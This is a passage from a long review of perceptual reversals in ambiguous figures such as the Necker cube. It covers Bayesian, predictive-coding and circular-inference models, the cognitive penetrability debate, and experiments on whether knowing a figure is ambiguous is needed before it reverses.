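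The Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampling procedure, shows how sampling can produce reversals. Suppose the posterior is 0.8 for cube A and 0.2 for cube B. At random moments, once a second on average, the algorithm proposes a switch to the other cube. It always accepts a switch from B to A, but accepts a switch from A to B only one time in four, the ratio of their probabilities (0.2/0.8). Phases of A therefore last 4 seconds on average and phases of B last 1 second, so A is seen 80% of the time. With a balanced figure, an expectation that raises the prior for A from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise A's share of viewing time from 50% to 80%.

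This two-state sampler has no memory, so its dominance durations follow an exponential curve, unlike those of human observers. Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Multistability and Perceptual Inference*, got a more realistic curve by sampling the image in small patches. They modelled binocular rivalry as inferring one scene from two conflicting images, where any patch of either eye's image might be unusable because it is faulty or blocked. Neighbouring patches tend to show the same eye's image. The sampler updates each patch in turn, and the model counts a reversal once nine-tenths of the patches show the same image. The time before each patch changes is roughly exponential, but a reversal needs many successive changes, and the sum of many such times follows a gamma curve. The local updating also produces changes that start in one place and spread, as observers often report in rivalry.

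So the model produces a gamma curve of phase durations without any separate adaptation, but it matches human data only moderately. Gershman and colleagues fitted a curve with a shape value of 1.44 to their simulated durations, compared with about 3.7 for the observers of Pastukhov and colleagues, so the model produces too many very short phases.

### Predictive coding and unexplained error

In predictive coding, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and the lower levels return the mismatch, called the prediction error. How far the error changes the prediction depends on how certain each side is. In the simplest case,

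new estimate = prediction + K × (input − prediction), with K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_s²)

where σ_p² is the variance (uncertainty) of the prediction and σ_s² that of the sensory input. If the brain predicts a slant of 10 degrees, the eyes indicate 20 and both are equally uncertain, K is a half and the new estimate is 15. A more precise prediction, meaning one with a smaller variance, would move less.

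Weilnhammer, Stuke and colleagues (2017), in *A predictive coding account of bistable perception*, built a model of reversals on this scheme. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Seeing A sets up a "stability prior", an expectation that A will still be there a moment later.
2. The image supports A and B equally, so together with this prior it gives a posterior in favour of A.
3. Some probability remains for B. This is evidence that A leaves unexplained, and the model treats it as a prediction error.
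4. The error makes the stability prior less precise. At the next step the posterior leans towards A a little less, and the error is a little larger.
5. As the posterior approaches 0.5, a reversal becomes most likely. When B takes over, it gets a fresh and precise stability prior of its own.

Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted the model to the reports of 20 people who watched a Lissajous figure in a brain scanner. The figure is a moving curve that looks like a solid object rotating in one direction or the other, and the perceived direction reversed every 9.3 seconds on average. People whose fitted stability prior started out more precise had fewer reversals (a correlation of −0.88). Precision estimated from the first two runs also predicted the number of reversals in the third (−0.76). These correlations support the model less than they seem to, because the starting precision is largely a restatement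 of how often someone's percept reverses. The second correlation therefore mostly shows that individual reversal rates are stable, and the researchers themselves call the first a sanity check.

The brain data are more interesting because they bear on the dispute over whether frontal areas cause reversals or merely respond to them. The modelled prediction error correlated with activity in the insula and the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain. Activity there climbed gradually before a reversal, which a mere reaction to the reversal would not do. But adaptation in visual neurons also builds up during a phase, and a frontal area that tracked it would show the same climb. The researchers compared their analysis with two others, one based on the moments of reversal and one on whether the figure was ambiguous. Neither included a signal that grew within a phase, so the comparison cannot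 distinguish prediction error from other signals that grow in the same way.

### Circular inference

*A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* (Leptourgos, Bouttier and colleagues, 2020) attributes reversals to a fault in the inference itself. Suppose someone mentions a hunch to a friend, the friend repeats it a week later, and the first person takes this as independent confirmation. The brain could make the same mistake. A higher area that favours the view from above biases a lower area, which then sends back a signal that the image looks like a cube seen from above. Unless inhibition removes the higher area's own contribution from that signal, the higher area counts its expectation as new evidence. The brain overcounts the prior in these "descending loops" and the sensory evidence in "ascending loops".

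Overcounting a prior turns a slight leaning into near certainty. A prior of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. Counted three times, it gives odds of 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77. Counted six times, it gives a probability of 0.92. So the theory explains why an ambiguous drawing looks like a definite cube, which plain Bayes' rule does not.

To get reversals, the theory follows the belief over time. Let L be the log odds in favour of the view from above. With no preference for either view,

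dL/dt = −r(e^L − e^−L) + aL + wS

Here r is the rate at which the brain assumes objects change, a is the strength of the descending loops, and wS is the weighted sensory input, which for a perfectly ambiguous cube is noise with an average of zero. The first term is a leak that pulls L back towards 0, because old evidence loses value when the world may have changed.

Without loops (a = 0), the leak keeps the belief near 0 and the observer stays unsure. Now suppose r = 0.5 per second and a = 2. At L = 0.1, a probability of about 0.52, the leak pulls L down at 0.1 per second while the loops push it up at 0.2, so a small leaning grows. At L = 3, a probability of 0.95, the leak pulls at 10 and the loops push at only 6, so the belief falls back. The two balance at about L = 2.18, a probability of 0.90, and by symmetry at about L = −2.18, a probability of 0.10. The observer sees the cube from above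 whenever L is positive. Occasionally the noise carries L across zero, the loops drive it to the opposite balance point, and the cube flips. Two stable percepts require a to be greater than 2r, so a brain that assumed a very changeable world would not have them.

An expectation makes changes towards one view more likely than changes towards the other. A moderate expectation makes the favoured view last longer each time it appears. A strong one removes the other view's balance point, so the observer has only one stable percept.

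### Active inference and eye movements

Active inference extends predictive coding to actions, which the brain chooses partly for the information it expects them to provide. Novicky, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation*, simulated an observer of the Necker cube that can look at the lower-left corner, the upper-right corner or a neutral starting point. It associates each corner with one orientation of the cube. After looking at one corner for a while, it moves its gaze to the other and takes what it finds there as evidence for the other orientation, and the percept reverses.

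This is close to what Necker reported about his crystal, where the corner he looked at came forward. Dobbins and Grossmann also found that cubes on the left of their array looked as if seen from the right about twice as often as cubes on the right did, and one of their explanations is that the face nearer the centre of gaze has an advantage. However, the simulation assumes the link between corner and orientation. Nothing in the drawing makes either corner better evidence for one cube than for the other. Eye movements also cannot be necessary, since observers who keep their eyes on a fixation point still see reversals. An earlier version of the theory, which Novicky and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by letting attention move while the eyes stay still. Uncertainty about the unattended part of the figure builds up until attention shifts there.

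### An experiment with cues and instructions

Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues used the Necker cube to test whether prior and evidence add up as Bayes' rule requires. They analysed data from 55 participants after excluding 10 others with outlying results. Participants looked at a central point while a cube stayed on the screen. About every 1.5 seconds, a sound prompted them to press a key to report their current view of the cube, 25 times per run for 30 runs.

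The evidence came in five levels. The cube was either evenly grey or had a weak or strong shadow that favoured the view from above or the view from below. The prior differed between four groups:

- Fifteen people saw the normal cube and received no extra information, so they had only their own bias towards the view from above.
- Fourteen read, correctly, that most people tend to see the cube from above.
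- Fourteen read the opposite, that most people tend to see it from below.
- Twelve saw a tilted cube, to which the bias should not apply.

Without shadows, answers for the tilted cube did not differ reliably from chance, as intended. Shadows shifted answers in the intended direction. The false instruction lowered the overall share of "from above" answers by about 10 percentage points, while the true one made no reliable difference. The effects did not simply add up, because the shadows made more difference to people who had read the false instruction than to those who had read the true one or who saw the tilted cube.

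The researchers then compared three models. The first added the log odds of prior and evidence, as Bayes' rule does. The second limited the trust placed in each before adding them. The third was a circular model, in which prior and evidence each leak into the other before the brain combines them. With full trust and no prior, the circular model counts the evidence three times. With limited trust, each contribution levels off as it grows. Prior and evidence that agree soon reach this ceiling, so a shadow adds little. The false instruction cancels much of the natural bias, so the shadow has more effect. The same ceiling explains why the true instruction had so little effect. The circular model scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and it still scored best when the researchers left out any one participant.

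The uneven effect of the shadows is weaker evidence against Bayes' rule than it first appears, because the researchers measured the effect as a share of answers, and on that scale the rule predicts some unevenness. Adding 1 to the log odds moves a share of 50% to 73%, but it moves a share of 80% only to 92%. People who had read the false instruction were nearer 50%, so the rule predicts a larger shift in their answers. This cannot explain why the group with the tilted cube, who were also near 50%, responded less to the shadows. But the tilted cube is a different drawing, and the same shadow may be a weaker cue on it. In the circular model, the smaller effect in this group depends on the researchers' decision to give trust in the prior no effect for the tilted cube. They had a reason for that decision, and the circular model also performed best when they dropped it, though its advantage was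 small in some of their other comparisons.

The instruction may also have changed people's answers rather than what they saw. Someone who has just read that most people see the cube from below might press the key for that view more readily. Leptourgos and colleagues reply that such a bias would shift answers equally at every level of shadow, which did not happen. That is true of a bias that ignores the picture, but a person who follows the instruction only when the percept is unclear would also produce an uneven shift.

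### Where the predictions differ from those of the competition model

The competition model makes many of the same predictions as the inference view. A small extra input has its largest effect when the two populations are evenly matched, so both accounts predict that hints matter most with ambiguous figures. Safavi and colleagues describe how inference theorists adopt the parts of the competition model under new names. Inhibition becomes rivalry between explanations, and adaptation becomes a way to keep a sampler from getting stuck on one interpretation. *Neural Dynamics as Sampling* goes further and presents a simulated network of spiking neurons that samples from a posterior, with perceptual multistability as a demonstration. If the brain works like that, the two accounts describe one process at different levels, and no experiment on reversals could distinguish them.

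Particular versions do disagree, and the evidence is mixed. The competition model needs an added facilitation to explain why observers tend to see a figure the same way again after it has disappeared for several seconds. The circular model explains this without any addition, because the belief stays at one of its two balance points until the figure returns.

Gaps of less than about half a second tend to destabilise the percept instead. Adaptation explains this, but the circular model does not predict it. The circular model also produces exponentially distributed phase durations, with far too many short phases. The researchers who proposed it suggest remedies such as smoother noise or a mechanism resembling adaptation, but admit that these would be ad hoc. The model also predicts no correlation between the lengths of successive phases, so the weak effect of perceptual history that Pastukhov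 and colleagues measured is evidence for adaptation.

Leptourgos and colleagues propose testing their theory by measuring confidence. If a percept is a belief with a strength, an observer who is biased towards the view from above should also be more confident while seeing it. This prediction has no counterpart in the equations of the competition model. The test would need care, since people may feel more confident about a percept merely because they see it more often.

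### Can a prior explain anything?

If an observer sees the cube from above 63% of the time, a prior of 0.63 fits that result perfectly, but a different prior could have been chosen to fit any other percentage. A prior chosen after the fact to match the behaviour it is meant to explain adds nothing to a description of that behaviour.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the psychiatric research that Safavi and colleagues review. People with schizophrenia have a weaker bias towards seeing the cube from above, which suggests that their priors are weak. But expectations learned in the laboratory affect them more than they affect other people, and their binocular rivalry is unusually stable. Both findings suggest strong priors. Lifelong and learned priors may depend on different mechanisms. But if researchers can explain one result by a weak prior and the next by a strong one, they need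 some independent way to predict which to expect.

The inference view has similar freedom in explaining the effects of recent experience. What someone has just seen can attract the next percept or repel it. A prior naturally explains attraction, but repulsion is harder to explain this way. *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* aims to explain both effects in ambiguous lattices of dots, by letting the first lattice change both the prior for the second and how the senses encode it. With both changes allowed, neither attraction nor repulsion can refute the approach. A harder test is whether the model can also reproduce a correlation in the experiment it addresses, where people with a larger attractive effect tended to have a larger repulsive one too.

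The additions that make these models produce reversals involve further modelling choices. Novicky and colleagues show that different combinations of three settings in their simulation lead to similar reversal rates, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which setting an expectation has changed. In sampling models, the results depend on the sampler. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, note that the times between reversals of the Necker cube are weakly correlated and that these correlations fade very slowly. In their simulations of another task, independent sampling produced no such correlations, a simple random walk produced correlations that were too strong, and several linked random walks produced about the right kind. Producing reversals is an easy test for a model to pass, and new models keep passing it. Varma (2026), in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based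 Model for Multimodal Cognition*, offers an account of the Necker cube as part of a theory that also covers language and memory.

A fairer test fixes the numbers in advance. Suppose a figure is otherwise balanced, and one cue alone makes people see A 70% of the time while another alone makes them see it 80% of the time. The odds of seeing A are then 2.33 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the cues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds and predicts 9.33 to 1 for both together, or 90% of the time, with nothing to adjust. Moreno-Bote and colleagues, cited by Leptourgos and colleagues, found that this kind of multiplication describes well how cues combine in a bistable display. Those cues were in the picture, however. The simple rule fitted less well when one influence was a sentence about what most people see, and such an instruction might change a person's answer without changing the percept.

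## The view that expectation steers looking and answering but not seeing

An instruction can also change where people look. Some philosophers and psychologists think that expectations affect perception only indirectly, by steering attention and gaze beforehand or memory and answers afterwards. They reject cognitive penetrability, the claim that beliefs or wishes can directly alter perceptual processing. On their view, someone who expects a duck may look at a different part of the duck-rabbit or be quicker to say "duck", but the visual system treats the image as it would have without the expectation.

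Proponents of this view were reacting to the New Look, a movement that began in the 1940s. Its leading figure, the psychologist Jerome Bruner, held that needs and expectations shape perception down to its lowest levels. In one of his experiments, people saw a B with gaps in it that could equally be read as a 13, and they more often reported whichever one the context had led them to expect. The dispute is mostly over whether expectation changes what people see in such cases or only where they look and how they answer.

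### What a belief would have to change

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set out the case in detail in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999). He argued that a belief penetrates a process only if it alters the result in a way that makes sense given what the belief is about. Understanding a newspaper is penetrable because a new fact changes how people understand a story in a way that fits the fact. By contrast, someone who expects a gory scene in a film and closes their eyes sees darkness. The belief does not penetrate vision here, because it was about gore and the visual system is working as before with less light.

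Pylyshyn applied the claim only to "early vision", the part of vision that turns an image into a description of surfaces in depth. In his account, thinking can influence the outcome before early vision, when people direct attention to a place or a property, and afterwards, when they use memory to decide what the thing is. The depth of a Necker cube comes from early vision, whereas recognising a duck also requires memory. An effect of belief on the cube would therefore be stronger evidence against the theory than an effect on the duck-rabbit. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, made the bolder claim that no experiment had yet shown that beliefs, desires or language directly change anything people see, including the conscious percept.

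### Illusions that survive knowledge

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* notes that they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Pylyshyn gives an example closer to the rotating dot sphere. People who watch suitable moving dots on a monitor see a solid object turning in depth, although they know that the screen is flat. If vision drew on everything a person believed, that knowledge should change what they see.

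Illusions that persist when viewers know the truth are good evidence that some beliefs have no effect on some visual processes, but they don't show that beliefs never affect vision. Illusions are also a hard test, because a belief has to overcome strong cues in the image. An influence too weak to correct the Müller-Lyer illusion could still determine which way a Necker cube appears to face.

### Attention, memory and answers

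The philosopher Paul Churchland (1988) argued that expectation does affect seeing, because people soon learn to flip ambiguous figures at will by changing their assumptions about the object. Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that they do it by changing where they look. Believing that the figure is a duck does not help, and wanting to see a duck does not help much, but looking at the right spot does, and the flip then follows automatically. Fodor compared Churchland to someone who claims to choose their heart rate but changes it by touching their toes a hundred times.

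Keeping the eyes still does not rule out this kind of explanation, since people can shift attention without moving their eyes. Firestone and Scholl cite experiments in which how people saw a Necker cube depended on which corner they attended to, and explain that attended surfaces tend to look closer. Pylyshyn makes a similar point about reversals of afterimages, so shifts of attention alone may explain the control over these reversals that Leopold and Logothetis reported.

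Memory is another possible explanation. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters for about a twentieth of a second and had to decide whether each was a word. They did better with words related to morality, such as "illegal", than with others, such as "limited", which seemed to show that moral words are easier to see. But the moral words were related to one another, and people recognise a word more easily after a related one. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothing and found a similar advantage. An observer who expects a duck may likewise have ducks ready in memory, and recognise one sooner without seeing the drawing differently.

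People may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Volunteers who wore a heavy backpack judged a hill steeper, but not when the experimenters told them the backpack held monitoring equipment.

Sincere answers can be misleading too. In another experiment, people who had just thought about unethical actions rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with grey patches. If everything looked darker, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have cancelled out. People still chose a darker patch, so thinking about unethical actions probably hadn't changed how the room looked.

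Few of these experiments used ambiguous figures. In one that did, scary music made people more likely to interpret a drawing that could be an alligator or a squirrel as an alligator. Firestone and Scholl object that the experimenters did not measure attention. The objection is fair, but it does not show that attention caused the effect. They acknowledge having less evidence for the attention explanation, which matters most for ambiguous figures, than for the others.

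### The solids nobody sees

Another argument starts from the fact that people can see only two wire solids in the Necker drawing, although infinitely many fit its lines because the drawing does not specify depth.

Scientific American's *Ambiguities and Perception* (2007) argues that the Necker cube proves expectation has little power over perception, although textbooks often use ambiguous figures to illustrate its power. The visual system has already rejected countless other solids, and people cannot see them however hard they try. They can choose only between the two remaining cubes. Fodor similarly points out that people cannot decide which figures are ambiguous or what the alternatives are.

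Pylyshyn attributes this narrowing to rules built into early vision, which suit the usual geometry of the world and operate whatever the observer believes. An inference theorist would say that crooked wire shapes have a very low prior probability. On either account, the fact that observers don't see the other shapes suggests a limit on what momentary expectation can do, but expectation may still help determine which of the two cubes they see.

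The list of candidate interpretations is not entirely fixed, either. Lupyan (2017), in *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know*, mentions a person who was blind from the age of 3 to 43 and, after regaining sight, described the Necker cube as a "square with lines". So seeing even the two usual cubes seems to depend on visual experience. According to Scientific American, people stuck on one view of some pictures can switch once they hear there is another. A stricter test would be to show people a crooked wire solid that matches the Necker drawing from one angle, and check whether they could learn to see it in the drawing.

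### Lupyan's reply

The psychologist Gary Lupyan accepts that knowledge often affects perception through attention, but thinks that such effects still count. Toe-touching is a poor example of mental control because it speeds up the heart whatever the person's reason for doing it, so Lupyan compares attention with a placebo instead. In one experiment, people who believed they had received a painkiller felt less pain from an electric shock and had a slower heart rate. A drug that blocks the body's own opioids abolished both effects. The belief had apparently worked by releasing opioids, so the opioids are part of the belief's effect, not a rival explanation for it. Lupyan argues that attention is likewise one of the ways knowledge changes perception.

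One way to exclude attention is to say that it comes after perception and selects among things vision has already processed. Someone scanning a gallery for Picassos may be selecting in roughly this way. But attention also changes the responses of sensory neurons. In vision, it does so at least as early as the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. It can even change how much contrast an object seems to have.

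The other way to defend this view is to treat attention as a change in input before perception, like moving the eyes. Lupyan accepts this for attention to a place. Attending to the left helps people see anything on the left, whether they are checking for cars or pedestrians, so the effect does not depend on the content of their thoughts. But people can also attend to a kind of thing. Hearing the word "dog" helps them see dogs in particular.

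Lupyan cites evidence that which view of the Necker cube people see depends more on which one they intend to see than on where they look. In one experiment, intention had as much effect on a tiny cube as on one about ten times larger. The critical areas of the tiny cube spanned less than one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. If intention worked by moving attention between these areas, it should have had less effect on the tiny cube. The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that people attend to one face of the cube as an object, because that kind of attention need not depend on size.

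Lupyan also describes the effects of verbal hints. One drawing looks to many people like a few flat lines, but it can also be seen as an embossed letter E. Without a hint, 44% of 50 people saw the E, compared with about 92% of another 50 who were told beforehand that they might see a letter. About 10% of people saw the trumpet in a two-tone picture without a hint, compared with about 40% of those who knew that the picture contained a musical instrument.

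Pylyshyn argues that hints help people solve puzzle pictures by guiding their search for the informative parts. Once people find those parts, early vision organizes the picture without further help from the hint. This is plausible for pictures that take several seconds to solve. Lupyan replies that seeing a two-tone picture as meaningful also helps people judge whether two such pictures are identical, and that a larger early brain response accompanies this improvement. The task has a right answer, so a wish to please the experimenter is unlikely to explain the improvement. But knowing where the informative parts are might still help people compare the pictures.

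### The parallel argument for hearing

In *Is the auditory system cognitively penetrable?*, Brogaard and Gatzia (2015) use two illusions to argue that hearing is cognitively impenetrable. In one, the tritone illusion, listeners hear two tones whose note names are clear but whose octave is not. The tones are half an octave apart, such as C followed by F sharp, so the second is equally far from the first whether the pitch moves up or down. Some listeners hear the pair rise and others hear it fall. Californians tended to hear a rise where Britons heard a fall, and children tended to agree with their mothers even if they had grown up in a different region. Past experience therefore seems to matter, but learning how the tones are arranged does not change what people hear.

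In the McGurk illusion, vision changes what people hear. When the sound "ba" accompanies a video of someone mouthing "ga", people typically report hearing "da", even after learning that the sound is "ba". Firestone and Scholl do not count such influences of one sense on another as cognitive, because they are very fast and involuntary.

Brogaard and Gatzia cite no experiment to show that the illusions survive an explanation. They also define penetration narrowly, so that it includes explicit reasoning but not expectations that come from experience. They mention a study by Windmann in which listeners' expectations affected how clear the McGurk illusion was and, to some extent, how often it occurred, but they do not count this as penetration. Another example is sine-wave speech, an artificial version of speech. People tend to hear it as tones or whistles until they learn the message, and then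 many start to hear words. Brogaard and Gatzia think expectation probably explains the change, but they do not count this as penetration either. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still believe that expectation often selects what people hear.

### Which part of the dispute is about words

Much of the dispute about vision also depends on definitions. Quilty-Dunn, in *Attention and Encapsulation*, argues that no effect of attention violates encapsulation. An encapsulated process can use only its own store of information, and attention can change how perceptual processing works without giving it access to the person's beliefs. Lupyan could agree with Quilty-Dunn about everything that happens in the brain and still call the result cognitive penetration.

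The sides also disagree about what perception includes. Pylyshyn accepts that beliefs can affect vision as a whole, including recognition. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary on his article, argues that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most knowledge-based theories are about. Whether expectation affects perception of the duck-rabbit may therefore depend on whether seeing the shape as a duck counts as perception or recognition.

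Even Firestone and Scholl accept that attention can sometimes "mold and choose" the winning percept, and they limit their objection to simpler shifts of focus. In the competition model, this richer kind of attention could be extra input to one population of neurons, which would change the percept in the same way whether or not the effect is called cognitive penetration.

There is still a factual question about whether perceptual processes ever use a belief directly. Quilty-Dunn gives the example of a belief that two things tend to occur together. If a perceptual process used that belief to handle the second thing more readily after the first appeared, perception would not be encapsulated.

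### Tests that would separate the sides

If expectation works only by changing where people look or attend, its effect should disappear when experimenters control gaze and either direct everyone's attention to the same corner of the figure or use it up with a second task. An effect that survived all these controls would be strong evidence against Fodor's comparison with toe-touching. But if the second task eliminated the effect, Lupyan could reply that the task had removed the mechanism by which expectation changes perception, just as blocking opioids stopped the placebo from working.

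A more informative experiment would test whether the effect follows the content of the belief. Suppose everyone attends to the same corner of a Necker cube, but half expect to see the cube from above and half from below. Extra attention to that corner should favour the same view in both groups. If each group instead saw its expected view more often, the change would have the logical connection to belief that Pylyshyn's definition requires. Quilty-Dunn would still want to know whether vision had used the belief itself or attention had favoured one interpretation.

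The experimenters would also have to show that the groups differed in more than their answers. They could use a measure that needs no report, such as reflexive eye movements, or ask about an aspect of appearance that changes with the percept. When a drawing of a solid reverses, the apparent brightness of its faces can also change, so observers could judge brightness without saying which face was in front. The two groups would have to distribute their attention over the drawing in the same way because, as Pylyshyn notes, the parts people attend to tend to look nearer and brighter.

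## Whether people must know a figure is ambiguous before it reverses

If reversals come from competition between groups of neurons, people who have never heard of ambiguous figures should still see them reverse. The psychologist Irvin Rock and several colleagues doubted this. Participants in most experiments on reversals already know that the figure can change, and many have practised changing it. When Rock's group tested people who did not know the figure could change, many saw no reversal.

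Knowing that a drawing is ambiguous leads people to expect a change, but not to expect the vase more than the faces. These experiments therefore measure whether, how soon and how often people reverse a figure, not which percept they favour.

### The experiments by Rock and colleagues

Horlitz and O'Leary describe a 1977 experiment in which Girgus, Rock and Egatz showed students a series of drawings that included two reversible figures, the vase-faces figure and one that can be seen as a hallway or a pyramid. Without mentioning reversals, the experimenter tapped a pencil every five seconds, and at each tap the students said what they saw. After one minute 50% of the students had reversed the figures, and in a three-minute version 65% had. Once the experimenters had explained that the figures were reversible and shown the students both interpretations of each, every student reversed them within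 30 seconds.

Rock and Mitchener found an even larger difference in 1992. Only about a third of their uninformed participants reversed the figures within 30 seconds. According to Zhang's 2022 master's thesis at Michigan State University, *We Don't Need to Know What We See*, most participants went from no reversals to one every four or five seconds once they knew about the alternatives. Both teams also interviewed participants afterwards to check for reversals the participants had seen but not mentioned.

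Even these results don't show that knowledge is strictly necessary, since between a third and two-thirds of the uninformed participants saw the figures reverse. But they may have seen such pictures before. Doherty and Wimmer explain in *Children’s understanding of ambiguous figures* that this possibility led Rock and others to test preschool children, who are less likely to have seen them. No uninformed child reported a reversal in 60 seconds.

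But preschool children often fail to reverse figures even when they know both interpretations. In Doherty and Wimmer's own experiment, only about a third of 65 informed children aged three to five reported a reversal. Most of the four-year-olds could name both interpretations, but most of them did not see the picture change. So uninformed children may fail for some reason other than a lack of information. Rafetseder, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures task*, cite evidence that most uninformed children between five and nine also do not reverse ambiguous figures.

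Rafetseder and colleagues also distinguish between knowing that a figure is ambiguous and knowing what its interpretations are. Rock, Hall and Davis compared the two in 1994 with a drawing similar to the Necker cube. About 50% of people reversed it with no information, and 63% did when they knew it was reversible and were trying to reverse it. When the experimenters told the same people what the interpretations were, 94% reversed it. Most of the improvement seems to have come from knowing the interpretations.

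In another of their experiments, every participant knew both interpretations, but this was not enough to make most of them report a reversal in one of the tasks. The ambiguous figure was shown to one eye and a random pattern to the other. Only 20% of people reported that the figure reversed when the task was to report which picture was dominant, compared with 93% when the task was to report what they saw in the figure. So the effect of knowledge may depend on whether people use it to look for the other interpretation.

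### Problems with the early experiments

In the 1977 and 1992 experiments, the informed test always came second. By then, participants had spent longer with the figures, and some had already reversed them. If one reversal makes the next more likely, some of the improvement came from practice. Zhang notes that most of the uninformed reversals in Rock and Mitchener's experiment came near the end of the viewing period, which is consistent with an effect of exposure. Practice could also explain some of the improvement from 63% to 94% in the 1994 experiment.

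The questions may also have made uninformed participants suspicious. Someone who has just said "a vase" and has to answer again five seconds later may wonder what else the picture could be. Such hints make the effect of knowledge look smaller, whereas testing informed people second exaggerates it.

Lindauer, in *Expectation and satiation accounts of ambiguous figure-ground perception* (1989), avoided the problem of order by testing separate groups of informed and uninformed people, 103 in all, on 12 or 13 figure-ground drawings. The uninformed people saw fewer meaningful shapes, but most of the drawings still shifted for many participants. Restricting head and eye movements made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge works only by changing where people look. People with unlimited time did no better than people with 30 seconds.

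Kosegarten and Kose (2014), in *Seeing reversals in ambiguous images*, tried to replicate Rock and Mitchener's result with separate groups. They randomly assigned 190 people to an informed or an uninformed condition and showed them six ambiguous and six unambiguous images. Informed people were significantly more likely to see reversals, so the order of conditions cannot explain the whole effect. But some uninformed people saw spontaneous reversals in most of the ambiguous images, and some informed people did not reverse all six. In these experiments, knowing that an image was ambiguous made reversals more likely but was neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

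### A sphere that tilts as it turns

Zhang wanted a task that would make sense to someone who didn't know the stimulus was ambiguous. Participants watched an ambiguous rotating sphere of dots that also tilted slowly one way and then the other, and everyone could see the tilting. Lines divided the screen into four quadrants, and participants pressed a key to show which quadrant the front of the sphere was moving towards. They pressed a different key whenever their answer changed.

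Suppose someone sees the front surface of the sphere moving to the right. As the sphere tilts, the correct answer changes from the upper right quadrant to the lower right and back again, so the person has something to report even if the perceived rotation never reverses. If it does reverse, the answer jumps to a quadrant on the left. Zhang could therefore count reversals without asking about them. Only two quadrants were possible answers at any moment, so Zhang could also identify people who were pressing keys carelessly.

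The uninformed group saw a still diagram and read that the sphere would rotate and tilt. The informed group saw the moving sphere and read that it could equally well be rotating in either direction, so their perception would probably fluctuate. Both groups then watched the sphere in six 30-second trials. The participants were students and took part online, on their own computers. Zhang analysed data from 472 of the 800 recruited, after excluding those who set up the display badly, missed the tilting, responded too slowly or gave too many impossible answers.

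All 472 participants reported at least one reversal. Over 180 seconds, the 229 uninformed participants reported an average of 32.9 reversals and the 243 informed participants 39.9, a statistically significant difference. The first reversal came after 10.0 seconds in the uninformed group and 8.76 seconds in the informed group, but this difference was not significant. Within the first 30 seconds, 223 of the 229 uninformed participants (97.4%) had reported a reversal, compared with about a third of Rock and Mitchener's uninformed participants.

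Averages can be misleading here because a few people reported very many reversals, including one informed participant who reported 314. Zhang therefore also compared the groups with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve represents one threshold, such as 30 reversals. Its horizontal position is the proportion of the uninformed group who exceeded that threshold, and its vertical position is the proportion of the informed group who did.

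If the groups had the same distribution of reversals, the curve would be a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it. If every informed participant reversed more often than every uninformed one, the area would be 1. Zhang's area was 0.579, so a randomly chosen informed participant had about a 58% chance of reversing more often than a randomly chosen uninformed one, counting ties as half. This is only slightly above the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

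The early experiments imply a much larger effect. If half of the uninformed students and all of the informed ones reversed a figure, the area would be 0.75 even counting only whether each person reversed it at all. Zhang's area would be 0.5 on that measure, because everyone reversed the figure.

Many uninformed participants may already have known about ambiguous displays, since about 60% of all participants said they had heard of them. After the experiment, Zhang asked people whether, while watching, they had thought the display was ambiguous.

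| Instructions | Thought it was ambiguous | People | Average reversals in 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Yes | 176 | 41.2 |
| Informed | No | 67 | 36.6 |
| Uninformed | Yes | 135 | 35.7 |
| Uninformed | No | 94 | 28.8 |

The best evidence in the study comes from the 94 people in the last row. They had no instructions about ambiguity and said they had not suspected it, yet they reported a reversal about every six seconds.

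The size of the effect is less certain. The instructions did not separate the groups cleanly, since 59% of the uninformed group said they had thought the display was ambiguous, compared with 72% of the informed group. The area of 0.579 may therefore understate the effect of knowledge. But the question about ambiguity came just after one that explained what ambiguous displays are, so some people may have realised that the sphere was ambiguous only in hindsight. Others may have come to suspect this because they had seen so many reversals.

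The effect could also be smaller than it looks. The informed group read that they would probably see the direction change and that their task was to report each change. This may have made them more ready to press a key, which could account for some of their seven extra reversals.

Zhang and Brascamp (2022) later published the work in a journal as *Modest effect of knowledge on bistable perception of structure-from-motion*. They again concluded that knowledge had a small effect compared with the differences between individuals in each group.

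### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that Rock's group used still line drawings and Zhang used a moving sphere. Zhang cites evidence that people who see frequent reversals in one rotating stimulus tend to see them in others, but that their reversal rates for rotating and still stimuli are only weakly related or unrelated. Reversals of the two kinds of stimulus may therefore depend partly on different mechanisms, and a result for the sphere may not hold for the Necker cube.

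*Rapid Perceptual Switching of a Reversible Biological Figure* provides more evidence that moving stimuli reverse readily. The experimenters told 17 people that a walking figure would change direction at random. Over ten minutes most saw many reversals, sometimes several hundred, and an ambiguous rotating cylinder produced similar numbers. Most were surprised to learn that the walker had never changed direction. They did not know about the ambiguity, but they expected changes, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the movement or the instructions mattered more. Zhang's uninformed participants, who had not read that the rotation could reverse, still saw frequent reversals.

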